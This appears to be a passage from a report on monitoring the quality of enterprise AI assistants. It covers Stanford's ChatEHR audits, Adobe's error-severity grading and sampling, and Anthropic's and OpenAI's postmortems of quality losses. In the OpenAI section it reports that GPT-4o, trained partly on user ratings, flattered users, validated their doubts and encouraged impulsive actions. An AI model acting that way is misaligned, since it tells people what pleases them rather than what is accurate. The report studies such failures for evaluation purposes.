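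Incident sharing was also unsettled. Participants didn't know whether to report bad model behaviour through the same channels as security vulnerabilities. According to the literature, there is no central body to report to, and each public incident database has its own criteria. A company that discovers a failure in a widely used assistant therefore has no obvious way to warn other companies that use it.

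AI 800-4, whose workshops and literature search ended by June 2025, catalogues problems but doesn't recommend particular thresholds or sample sizes. Companies have to set these themselves, so detailed accounts from working systems are valuable.

### ChatEHR at Stanford

One of the fullest published accounts is *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026). It covers the first three months after the launch of ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built for its own clinicians. The user selects part of one patient's record, and the software gives the model all of that part, whereas most enterprise assistants search for a few passages. Stanford opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians on 9 September 2025, and 1,075 people completed the required training video and became routine users.

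The team monitors system integrity (response times, errors and usage), performance (the quality of the answers) and impact (cost and benefit). Most answers arrived within 20 seconds, though those for the largest records took up to 50.

To measure performance, the team first had to find out what people were asking. Software sorted the questions into 849 clusters. Requests for summaries were the most common, at about 30% of questions. Clinicians checked 100 of these labels and agreed with about 70–74% of them, so any breakdown by task is approximate.

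About 5% of users gave feedback. Two-thirds of it was positive, as was 73% of the feedback on summaries of a patient's history. The team also ran a model judge on a 10% sample of conversations. The judge split each summary into short pieces, found the most similar parts of the patient's record and checked whether those parts supported every fact. The team had applied the same method to conversations from July, before the launch, which gave it a baseline.

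| Measure | July 2025 | 9 September to 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Claims missing from the record, per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Claims contradicting the record, per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

Quality held steady as the assistant expanded from about 150 pilot users to more than a thousand, so an alert based on the July baseline would not have fired. But the baseline was poor, and half of the summaries after launch still contained at least two unsupported claims. An alert for deterioration detects only decline, so someone has to decide separately whether the starting level is acceptable.

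Most ratings of summaries were positive, even though unsupported claims were common. Many of the errors may have been too small to bother anyone, but clinicians probably missed others. In the July sample, the errors were mostly confused dates, wrong numbers, and actions attributed to the wrong person, which are hard to spot without opening the record. All these figures are the judge's raw counts. Its misses and false alarms affect both periods, so the comparison between periods is more reliable than the figure for either one.

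About three-quarters of sessions contained only one question. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians mainly look things up, which fits the kinds of questions they asked. But the figure would also include people who gave up after a bad first answer.

Impact is the weakest measure. The chat cost about $1,500 a month in model fees, and the team values the time it saves at roughly $2.2 million a year. This assumes each of about 300 daily questions saves ten minutes, which the team didn't measure. Shah and colleagues warn that people may check answers less as they get used to the chat, and recommend tracking how often users open the source documents.

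Stanford's seven automations, which run a fixed prompt on many records, are easier to monitor because each has a set of correct answers. The team retests the automations against these answers when a model changes. It also periodically re-extracts the same patients' records and compares them with the stored copies, which reveals faults in the data feed that could be mistaken for model errors. A company could run a similar check on its leave assistant by retrieving the 2026 policy every night and confirming that the text matches HR's current version.

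### Logs and employees' privacy

Traces detailed enough to explain a bad answer can also reveal a lot about the person who asked. Someone who reads "How much parental leave do I get?" in a log may learn that an employee is expecting a child before the employee has told their manager. Removing names offers limited protection. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents that timestamps and details of activity could identify a user even if the stored identifier reveals nothing. Role and location can also identify someone, for example if the company has only one payroll clerk in Dublin.

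As in shadow running, a log that copies retrieved passages stores restricted text without the permissions that protected the originals. Anyone who breaks into the log can also read employees' questions. Outsiders were able to access chat logs from Lilli, the internal assistant at the consultancy McKinsey.

Teams that collect less data will miss some faults. Before launch, the Belgian hospital completed a data protection impact assessment, a formal review of the risks to the people whose data a system uses. During the pilot, its team studied how people used the assistant by having a model classify only the first message and title of each conversation, to protect patients' anonymity. The team learned that people mostly wanted summaries and facts from the record, but it couldn't detect wrong answers or mid-conversation changes of subject from this data. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025,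 when privacy controls restricted which conversations its engineers could read while they investigated a loss of quality.

Choosing how long to keep traces is also difficult. An employee who relies on the 16-week answer may not discover the mistake until they return to work about four months later. If the company deletes all traces after 30 days, it can't establish what the assistant told them. Keeping every conversation for years would solve that problem, but the company would then be storing much more sensitive text.

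A reasonable compromise is to delete questions and answers after a few weeks, unless someone has reported a problem, and to keep technical records such as document versions, permission decisions and software versions for longer. The company also needs an archive of old policies, so that staff can look up a document's wording by its version number. Four months later, the investigator could still see that the search returned the 2023 policy, but not how the model worded its reply. The technical records still describe individual employees, so the company should limit who can open them and log each time someone does.

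Employees also need to know what the company stores and who may read it. If they suspect that their manager can see their questions, some will probably ask a chatbot on a personal account instead. That chatbot won't have access to the company's leave policy, and its answer won't appear in the company's logs.

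## Estimating the rate of serious errors in live traffic

An alert can show that an assistant has changed, but not how many of its answers are seriously wrong. To estimate that, people have to grade a sample of real answers and agree on which errors count as serious. The most detailed public account of this work comes from Adobe, whose assistant is part of Adobe Experience Platform, a product companies use to manage data about their own customers. The assistant's users are marketers at those companies.

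*Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes how Adobe graded an early version of its assistant for marketers. The assistant uses Adobe's public documentation to answer questions about how the product works, and queries a database to answer questions about a company's own setup, such as which customer groups it has defined. Maharaj and colleagues continued the account in 2025, after the assistant's general release in June 2024.

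### Three levels of severity

The early version had an error rate of more than 50%, but customers didn't seem to think it was that bad, in surveys or regular feedback sessions. Maharaj and colleagues concluded that users tolerate some errors much better than others. People who grew up with search engines are used to rephrasing a query that fails. They get frustrated only when no wording works, and they can't react to an error they don't notice. Adobe therefore sorted errors into three levels.

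| Level | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | Looks right but is wrong | An invented explanation of a feature; a figure the user can't easily check |
| Severity 1 | Looks wrong, and the user can't recover | A generic error message; an answer that mixes up two sets of instructions |
| Severity 2 | Looks wrong, but the user can recover | A misunderstood question that works after rephrasing |

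Another possible, more worrying explanation for the customers' mild impressions is that many of the errors were Severity 0. Customers would then have underestimated the error rate because they believed the wrong answers.

By 2025, Adobe's engineering and research teams were concentrating on reducing Severity 0 errors to below 5%, presumably of all answers. At a 5% rate, an assistant that answered 10,000 questions a day would still give 500 convincing wrong answers.

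The scale ranks errors by whether the user can notice and fix them, not by how much damage they do. It ranks a convincing wrong answer about a rarely used setting above an error message that stops a marketer from finishing a campaign on time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead uses a model judge to score each error from 0 to 10 and describe its potential impact. A company needs both kinds of information, especially once its assistant can act. According to Adobe's user guide, *AI Assistant*, the newer "Next-Gen" version can carry out multi-step tasks. If an assistant sent a campaign to the wrong customers, the marketer might notice immediately but couldn't recall the emails by rephrasing the request.

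### Ratings from a few users

Adobe couldn't estimate the error rate from user ratings. In its first ratings, from ten customer organisations, users rated 10.7% of interactions positively and 13.1% negatively, and left the other 76% unrated. They rated 39% of interactions at one organisation and none at two others.

About 30% of the feedback came from a single user, and 55% of all ratings were negative. The negative share among everyone else was about 36% if that user gave only negative ratings, and about 79% if the user gave only positive ones. So one person's habits could change the result from mostly satisfied customers to mostly dissatisfied ones.

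Even so, Adobe's early customers rated far more answers than most users do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that 372 developers using Google's internal coding assistant rated only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with AI assistants.

Other user behaviour provides many more signals. The same 40,000 sessions contained 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each developer's next message, and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns. The model's label matched the human label in 75% of a sample of 150 turns.

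Like abandoned chats, though, these signals miss errors that users don't notice. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly wrong answer. User behaviour can help a company track Severity 1 and 2 errors, but the company needs graders to find Severity 0 errors.

### How graders decide the severity

Adobe preferred human grading to automated scores because it considered human judgments closer to what users experience. In the 2024 programme, it trained non-experts to grade large numbers of real interactions with identifying details masked, and assigned several people to each task. Engineers who knew the system then studied a sample of the errors to work out their causes.

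The definitions were hard to apply consistently because an answer that looks wrong to an expert may look fine to a novice, and a grader can't always tell whether a user eventually got the right information. Maharaj and colleagues therefore stopped relying on graders to choose a severity level directly. Graders instead answer narrower questions, and a decision tree derives the severity from their answers and from what the assistant did, such as whether it declined to answer.

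For the leave assistant from earlier sections, the questions might be:

1. Does the current policy contain the answer?
2. Did the assistant answer or decline?
3. Does every claim in the reply match the policy?
4. If not, could an employee see that something is wrong, for example because the reply contradicts itself?
5. Did the employee get the right answer later in the conversation?

The reply "You get 16 weeks" fails the third question, and nothing in it would make an employee suspicious, so the tree returns Severity 0. If the reply gave 16 weeks in one sentence and 20 in the next, an employee could see the problem, and the error would be Severity 1 or 2, depending on the answer to the fifth question.

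Adobe says this makes grading more consistent but doesn't report how often its graders agree. For the fourth question, graders still have to guess what another person would notice. The fifth is hard to answer when the employee closes the chat after one reply, because nobody knows whether rephrasing would have worked.

When graders disagree, an expert decides. This saves expert time, but it probably works least well for Severity 0 errors. If a wrong answer fools every non-expert grader, they will agree that it is right and no expert will see it. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of these errors. Both will miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if the same answers fool them both. A company that copies this design should also send experts a random sample of the answers on which its graders agreed.

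### The out-of-scope classifier

In Adobe's example of how it used the severity levels, a marketer might ask the assistant about Adobe Target, a separate product it doesn't cover. The early version sometimes gave convincing but wrong answers to questions outside its scope. These answers were the largest group of Severity 0 errors in the example.

Adobe trained a classifier to recognise and refuse out-of-scope questions. It reached 90% precision, so nine out of ten refused questions were out of scope. Maharaj and colleagues report that it prevented most errors of this kind.

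The classifier also refused some valid questions that the assistant might have answered correctly. If it refused 500 of 10,000 questions, about 50 of the 500 would be valid. These refusals were Severity 1 errors because users could see that something had gone wrong but had no way around it. The precision figure doesn't measure how many out-of-scope questions the classifier missed.

Adobe couldn't quickly make the classifier more precise, so it added an override to the interface that let users insist on an answer. Wrong refusals then did less harm and counted as Severity 2 errors.

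How well this works depends on the user. A marketer who isn't sure what the assistant covers may accept a wrong refusal, or may override a correct one and get an invented answer, although the refusal gives them a reason to doubt that answer. Adobe hasn't published how often either happens. In a March 2025 security fact sheet, Adobe (2025) describes an error message for out-of-scope questions but mentions no override, so it isn't clear whether the feature was still in use.

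The 2024 paper includes a table of errors from two sprints, or development cycles, one before Adobe introduced the classifier and one after.

| Errors in product answers | Sprint 1 | Sprint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0, out-of-scope questions | 21.6% | 6.2% |
| Severity 0, invented content | 17.0% | 16.4% |
| Severity 0, wrong documents retrieved | 13.6% | 14.0% |
| Severity 0, other model errors | 1.1% | 0.0% |
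| **All Severity 0** | **53.4%** | **36.6%** |
| **All Severity 1** | **46.6%** | **44.4%** |
| **Severity 2, wrong refusals** | **none** | **6.9%** |
| **Sum of the three levels** | **100.0%** | **87.9%** |

Maharaj and colleagues mark the data as illustrative and only the labels as real, so the table isn't evidence that the classifier worked. The second column doesn't sum to 100%, and the paper doesn't explain the missing 12.1%. The table may leave out a category of errors, or both columns may be percentages of the first sprint's errors, in which case the total fell by about 12%.

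Real data in this format would still be hard to interpret, because the percentages are shares of errors, not of answers. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors, 50 of them Severity 0. If a new classifier adds 25 wrong refusals and fixes nothing, the Severity 0 share falls from 50% to 40%. A company should divide each kind of error by the number of answers, so that new errors of one kind can't make another kind look rarer.

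Adobe also tried to make convincing errors easier to spot. Its team considered seven ways of explaining an answer and estimated how many of the Severity 0 errors from one period each could help with. The estimates ranged from none to all. The team weighed these against the engineering work and the mental effort for users, and focused on two. The current interface lets users open an answer's sources, read a step-by-step explanation and see the database query behind a figure. These features lower the severity of an error only if users look at them, and a marketer who can't read database queries won't learn much from seeing one.

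### Choosing which answers to grade

After the general release, Adobe's graders could no longer keep up with the questions. Hiring more was expensive, and few people knew the product well enough. The simplest alternative is to grade a random sample, but a small sample can easily contain too many questions on one subject and too few on another.

Maharaj and colleagues instead chose answers that together resembled the whole of the traffic, and gave each a weight. First, a language model converted every question and answer into an embedding, written φ(*q*, *a*). The software then looked for *k* answers and a set of weights *w* that solved this problem:

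minimise ‖ Σ *wᵢ* φ(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*) − Σ φ(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*) ‖², with no negative weights and exactly *k* weights above zero

The first sum adds up the embeddings of the chosen answers, each multiplied by its weight. The second adds up the embeddings of all the traffic. The smaller the squared distance between the two sums, the better the sample represents the traffic.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 interactions are about audiences and 100 are about data feeds, and the embeddings record only the subject, as (1, 0) for audiences and (0, 1) for data feeds. The embeddings sum to (900, 100). One interaction on each subject, weighted by 900 and 100, gives the same sum. A random sample of two would miss data feeds about 81% of the time.

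The method assumes that an answer's quality is a linear function of its embedding plus noise. If this is true and the two sums match, the weighted total of the graded answers differs from the total for all the traffic only because of the noise. In the example, two grades would be enough if quality didn't vary among the answers about audiences or among those about data feeds. Real answers on one subject do vary in quality, so a company has to grade many more.

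Checking every possible combination of answers would take too long. Adobe got its best results with an algorithm that Campbell and Broderick developed to speed up statistical modelling (*Bayesian Coreset Construction via Greedy Iterative Geodesic Ascent*, 2018). It scales all the embeddings to the same length and starts with the one closest in direction to the total. At each step, it adds the embedding that turns the combination most directly towards the total and adjusts the weights. Finally, it rescales the weights so that the sum has the right size.

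To test the method, Maharaj and colleagues used interactions that people had already graded. They estimated the share of errors at each severity level from samples of different sizes, repeating the experiment 1,000 times, and compared the estimates with the shares in the full graded set. They measured the difference using the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference across the levels.

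| Answers chosen by the algorithm | Random answers needed for the same accuracy | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 20% |
| 200 | 275 | 27% |
| 300 | 415 | 28% |
| 450 | 640 | 30% |

Choosing which 300 answers to grade saved Adobe 115 grades compared with random sampling, and Adobe estimates that the typical saving is about a day of an expert's work. The gain in precision is modest. If 5% of answers are Severity 0 errors, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.5 percentage points for a random sample of 300 and about ±2.1 for a random sample of 415.

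Neither sample is large enough to confirm reliably that an assistant has met the 5% target. With 300 random answers, the whole 95% confidence interval falls below 5% only if the team finds seven or fewer Severity 0 errors (2.3%). If the true rate were 4%, most samples of that size would be inconclusive.

The published gain may also overstate the benefit for Severity 0 errors. It is an average across severity levels, and the researchers chose the algorithm and embedding model that did best on their data. A convincing wrong answer can have nearly the same embedding as a right one, as with "You get 16 weeks" and "You get 20 weeks." In that case, matching embeddings gives a sample the right mix of subjects but does little to capture the errors within each subject.

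### Adding a model judge to the sample

Another way to save human work is to have a model judge grade many answers and people grade a random part of them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for how many human grades this requires:

1/*n*\* ≈ (1/*N*) × [1 + (1 − π)/π × (1 − *R*²)]

Here *n*\* is the number of human grades that would give the desired precision without a judge, *N* is the number of answers the judge grades, and π is the share of those that people also grade. *R*² measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the judge's grades predict the human ones. In Kim's example, when *R*² is 0.70, 65 human grades and 2,000 judge grades give the same precision as 200 human grades alone.

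Judges will rarely predict that well when errors are rare. The judge from the earlier section on scoring, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, has an *R*² of only about 0.33 at an error rate of 5%. With that judge, the team would need about 138 human grades instead of 65. That is 31% fewer than 200, close to what Adobe saved with weighted sampling. However many answers the judge graded, the team would still need about 133 human grades.

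Kim's estimate remains valid even if the judge is poor, because the company decides in advance how likely each answer is to reach a human grader. This is an important advantage over Adobe's algorithm. Adobe's doesn't choose answers at random, so its accuracy depends on how well the embeddings predict quality. A company could get some of the benefits of both by grouping answers by subject, drawing a random sample from each group and weighting the results.

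A company with very few human grades can also limit the range of error rates it considers plausible for the judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive this range from the human grades and choose the estimate within it that best fits the data. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates vary less. The average squared error fell by up to about 9%, or by up to 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence.

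None of this helps much with errors that occur once in 10,000 answers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that labelling randomly drawn outputs turned up no examples of most of the rare failures it studied, so a company has to look for such errors deliberately.

### Experts who try to cause errors

Adobe asks its own product experts to find questions the assistant gets wrong, especially complex ones, and uses a leaderboard to encourage them to compete. The experts report each error immediately and explain what went wrong, which helps the team tell whether the search missed a document, the model invented something or the documentation had a gap.

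This testing is a good way to catch Severity 0 errors because the experts already know the right answers. It can't provide an error rate, however, because the experts choose questions they expect the assistant to get wrong. If they report 40 errors in March and 20 in April, the assistant may have improved, or the experts may have had less time to test it. The leaderboard might also reward many small variations on one known fault, so awarding points for new kinds of error would make sense. Adobe doesn't publish how many errors the experts found or how many of those errors the random samples had missed.

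### Quarterly development and holdout sets

Adobe also uses its graded production questions to test new features. Near the end of each quarter, it samples recent traffic with the methods above, and experts label the questions and the assistant's decisions. Adobe splits the new questions into a development set and a smaller holdout set, and adds them to those from earlier quarters. It reserves the holdout questions for the final check and lets any team build with the development questions.

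The sets stay fixed for a quarter, so several teams can compare their changes on the same questions. Maharaj and colleagues use the holdout set to forecast how a change will affect the whole assistant's error rate. A team may improve its search model without improving the answers, for example because another component doesn't use the better passages.

To compare two versions, human graders need to grade only the replies that differ, such as 45 out of 300 after a new feature is added. But an unchanged reply can become wrong if its source document changes after experts label the set, so someone still has to keep the labels up to date.

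When Adobe launches a feature, the new grades for the holdout set become its reference labels. The development set may need much more relabelling.

Adding new questions to old ones keeps the test stable but makes it slower to reflect changes in what users ask. If Adobe added the same number every quarter and removed none, after two years only one-eighth of the questions would be from the latest quarter. A forecast of the current error rate should give recent questions more weight. Reusing the old holdout questions for final checks also risks overfitting to them. Maharaj and colleagues don't describe a rule for retiring questions.

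### What Adobe has not published

Adobe reports an early error rate of more than 50% and a later target of less than 5% for Severity 0 errors. It hasn't published the rates in between or announced whether it met the target. The dashboard in the 2024 paper shows illustrative data "of similar magnitude to production numbers". On its website, Adobe describes the effect on customers as "substantial" but gives no figures. Adobe announced that the 2025 paper won an award for work on AI incidents and best practices, but the paper contains no count of incidents.

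A later Adobe paper, *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), gives more figures. It describes an assistant for people attending the company's annual conference. Staff reviewed 624 interactions over four days and found 188 with faults that needed fixing. Of these, 79 were errors on general-information questions, such as where to park, which the assistant answers mainly from the event's guidebook. The share of questions that the assistant wrongly treated as out of scope fell from 4% to 3%. Internal testers submitted the questions, and negative ratings helped direct the review, so 188 out of 624 isn't an error rate for ordinary users. The paper also doesn't divide the faults by severity.

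Even a complete series of Severity 0 rates for the Experience Platform assistant might not show whether its answers had improved, because Adobe changed how it graded severity and opened the assistant to many more users between the two papers. Either change could have moved the measured rate on its own. Adobe could isolate the first effect by regrading a sample of old answers with the new grading questions, and the second by reporting rates for new and existing customers separately.

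Fewer Severity 0 errors would also not prove that Adobe had prevented incidents, since many wrong answers do no harm. To show that the programme reduced incidents, Adobe would need to count how often customers acted on a wrong answer, and compare customers who received an improvement early with similar ones who received it later. In 2024, Maharaj and colleagues planned controlled comparisons among new customers, but intended to measure engagement and productivity rather than incidents.

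## Quality losses that offline tests missed

Some quality losses start in the model service that an assistant calls, where the company running the assistant can't see them. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI. They involve model services and products that enterprise assistants may depend on, not companies' internal assistants, so they show how such losses happen but not how many employees got worse answers.

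### Three server faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. The complaints looked at first like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software that runs its models.

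On 5 August, that software began misrouting 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming version that could read much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing (how the system spreads requests across servers), and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor answers throughout a conversation while a colleague noticed nothing.

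The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made the model pick very unlikely words or symbols, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions. The third surfaced when engineers removed a workaround from December 2024. They thought they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

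| Fault | Models | Where it occurred | Began | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service, up to 16% of requests; Amazon Bedrock, up to 0.18%; Google Vertex AI, under 0.0004% | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Faulty word selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own service | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) |

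The problems a company saw therefore depended on where it bought the model. An assistant that called Sonnet 4 through Google's cloud would have been almost unaffected, while one that called it directly could have had all three problems.

The first public notice covered only part of this. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a status message in which Anthropic reported 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 and said it was also rolling back Opus 4. The dates match the corrupted-output fault, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days. A provider that finds a fault in one model should check every other model that runs on the same software.

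### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the models by hand, and releases changes to a small canary group first. It says its tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also admits it relied too heavily on noisy tests.

The early misrouting would have been hard to detect with an offline test. Even if every misrouted request were answered wrongly, a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect only four questions on average in a 500-question test. If the model normally gets 80% right, the standard error of the score is about nine questions, so the loss would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server would bypass the faulty routing and show no loss, however long it ran.

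A canary at the start of August would have had the same problem, because the fault grew only when engineers changed the load balancing 24 days later. A canary for that second change would have needed to measure where requests went as well as whether servers kept up. Anthropic doesn't report its canary results for each fault.

User reports provided some of the information that offline tests missed, but Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. The reported symptoms and their frequency also varied by platform. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

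### Three product changes in spring 2026

The next incident affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and two related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model service was unaffected. All the changes were in the software and instructions around the model, where a company that builds its own assistant also makes most of its changes.

**Lower reasoning effort.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before replying, from high to medium because long delays sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower quality on most tasks and much shorter delays. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April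 Anthropic changed it back to high.

Anthropic's tests detected the quality loss from this change, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore too harsh in concluding that internal testing failed to catch any of the three changes.

**Discarded reasoning.** On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break. The software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. They probably also used up their usage limits faster, because the software could no longer reuse stored text from earlier requests.

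The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product daily. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

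Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug that engineers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms such reviews raise.

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so before releasing it on 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later investigated by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

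### What users contributed in 2026

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems. It says users allowed it to find them by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples. In one example described by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before editing it to editing first. A company with full traces could run a similar analysis on its own assistant, for example to check whether it has started answering without opening the relevant policy.

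Users' diagnoses were less reliable than their observations. One user claimed on Reddit that brevity instructions remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and wrote a script to counteract them. The script addressed five suspected problems at once, and InfoQ reports no controlled comparison, so its apparent success does not confirm Anthropic's diagnosis, although InfoQ treats it as confirmation.

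*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives first attributed the complaints to announced changes that reduced delays and token use. Some customers had cancelled by the time the full account appeared on 23 April, and many suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the faults had specific technical causes. Outsiders can't check this. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic had said that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. That statement may still be literally true, because lowering the default effort left the model unchanged, but the distinction wouldn't help customers who got worse answers.

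### Two sets of promises

| Weakness | Promised in 2025 | Promised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests missed the loss | Tests that better separate working versions from broken ones | Broad tests on each model for every prompt change, removing lines one at a time |
| Testing differed from real use | Continuous tests on production systems | More staff on the exact public version |
| Diagnosis was slow | Tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy | Tools for reviewing prompt changes, and a better code reviewer |
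| Too many users met the fault | None listed | Waiting periods and gradual release for changes that might reduce quality |

The 2025 remedies mostly concern servers, and the 2026 ones concern the product around the model. The servers worked correctly in 2026, so the second incident doesn't prove that the first remedies failed. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the servers were working. The earlier work may have helped with this, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

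Anthropic had promised to test continuously in production, but this evidently wasn't enough to catch the faults in Claude Code. Either the tests didn't go through the public version of the program, or they didn't include the kinds of session that failed. The times to a first fix, 30 days for the misrouting and 34 for the lower effort setting, don't help much in judging progress, because the lower setting was a deliberate choice that Anthropic took a month to reconsider. To show that its remedies work, Anthropic would have to publish how many harmful changes its new tests stopped before release, and how long it took to find those that got through.

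### An update that users liked

OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update was a different kind of failure, because people inside the company had noticed something wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

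Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a live comparison (an A/B test), the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the model, which it now calls the wrong decision.

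The live comparison was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also among the measures in its A/B tests. If people reward agreement, training makes the model more agreeable, and the more agreeable model then scores better in the comparison. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter account, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

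An internal assistant could have the same fault. If an employee writes, "I'm pretty sure I get 26 weeks of parental leave, right?", an agreeable assistant says yes, and the employee gives it a thumbs-up. A tester can test for this by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong belief attached, and counting how often the answer changes.

Combining changes also contributed to the problem. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have made the model sycophantic when combined. Anthropic says its brevity instruction harmed quality in combination with other prompt changes. A team should therefore test the whole version it plans to release, even if it has already approved each change.

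OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when its A/B results look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. The volunteer trials might help least, since users had liked the flattering version too.

### Which losses better offline tests could have caught

| Loss | Could a better offline test have caught it? |
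|---|---|
| Flattering answers | Yes, with questions that state a wrong belief |
| Brevity instruction | Yes, and a broader test later did |
| Discarded reasoning | Yes, with a session on the public version that pauses for over an hour and then continues |
| Lower reasoning effort | The tests found it, but only users could show how much it mattered to them |
| Corrupted output | Possibly, with many replies from the same chips and settings |
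| Faulty word selection | Only by luck, unless the tests recreated the mix of requests that triggered it |
| Misrouting | No, because the fault was in how the system distributed live requests |

A team that tried to test every combination of pauses, settings and software versions would never release anything, so offline tests will miss some bugs, even those like the idle-session bug, where the right test is obvious now that the bug is public. It is more realistic to add one such test after each incident and rely on production checks for the combinations nobody thought of.

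### Drift without a faulty release

Drift can lower quality even when nobody has released a bad change. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) attributes drift in search to models that stay fixed after training while questions and documents change.

**New questions.** OpenAI said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Its tests had not kept up. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, had a similar problem in autumn 2025, when users complained that it was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. More sessions were running so long that the software had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, and tests confirmed that quality fell with each summary. Users were also connecting more outside tools. Codex would have kept scoring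 well on an old test set of short, simple sessions.

The Codex team also found some real faults. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. So when users say an assistant has got worse, the cause may be a mixture of small faults and changes in how they use it.

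**Changed documents.** A fixed set of questions can also give misleading results if the test uses an old copy of the documents. *ChurnBench* (2026) points out that most public search tests do this. Its own test changes the sources after the system has built its index.

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) measured how a system's answers change when only its document collection changes. The system answered 400 factual questions using one part of a large web collection, then again using all seven parts, with the same model, prompt and search settings. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the system answered every question twice in each condition. A model judge then compared the answers without knowing which condition they came from.

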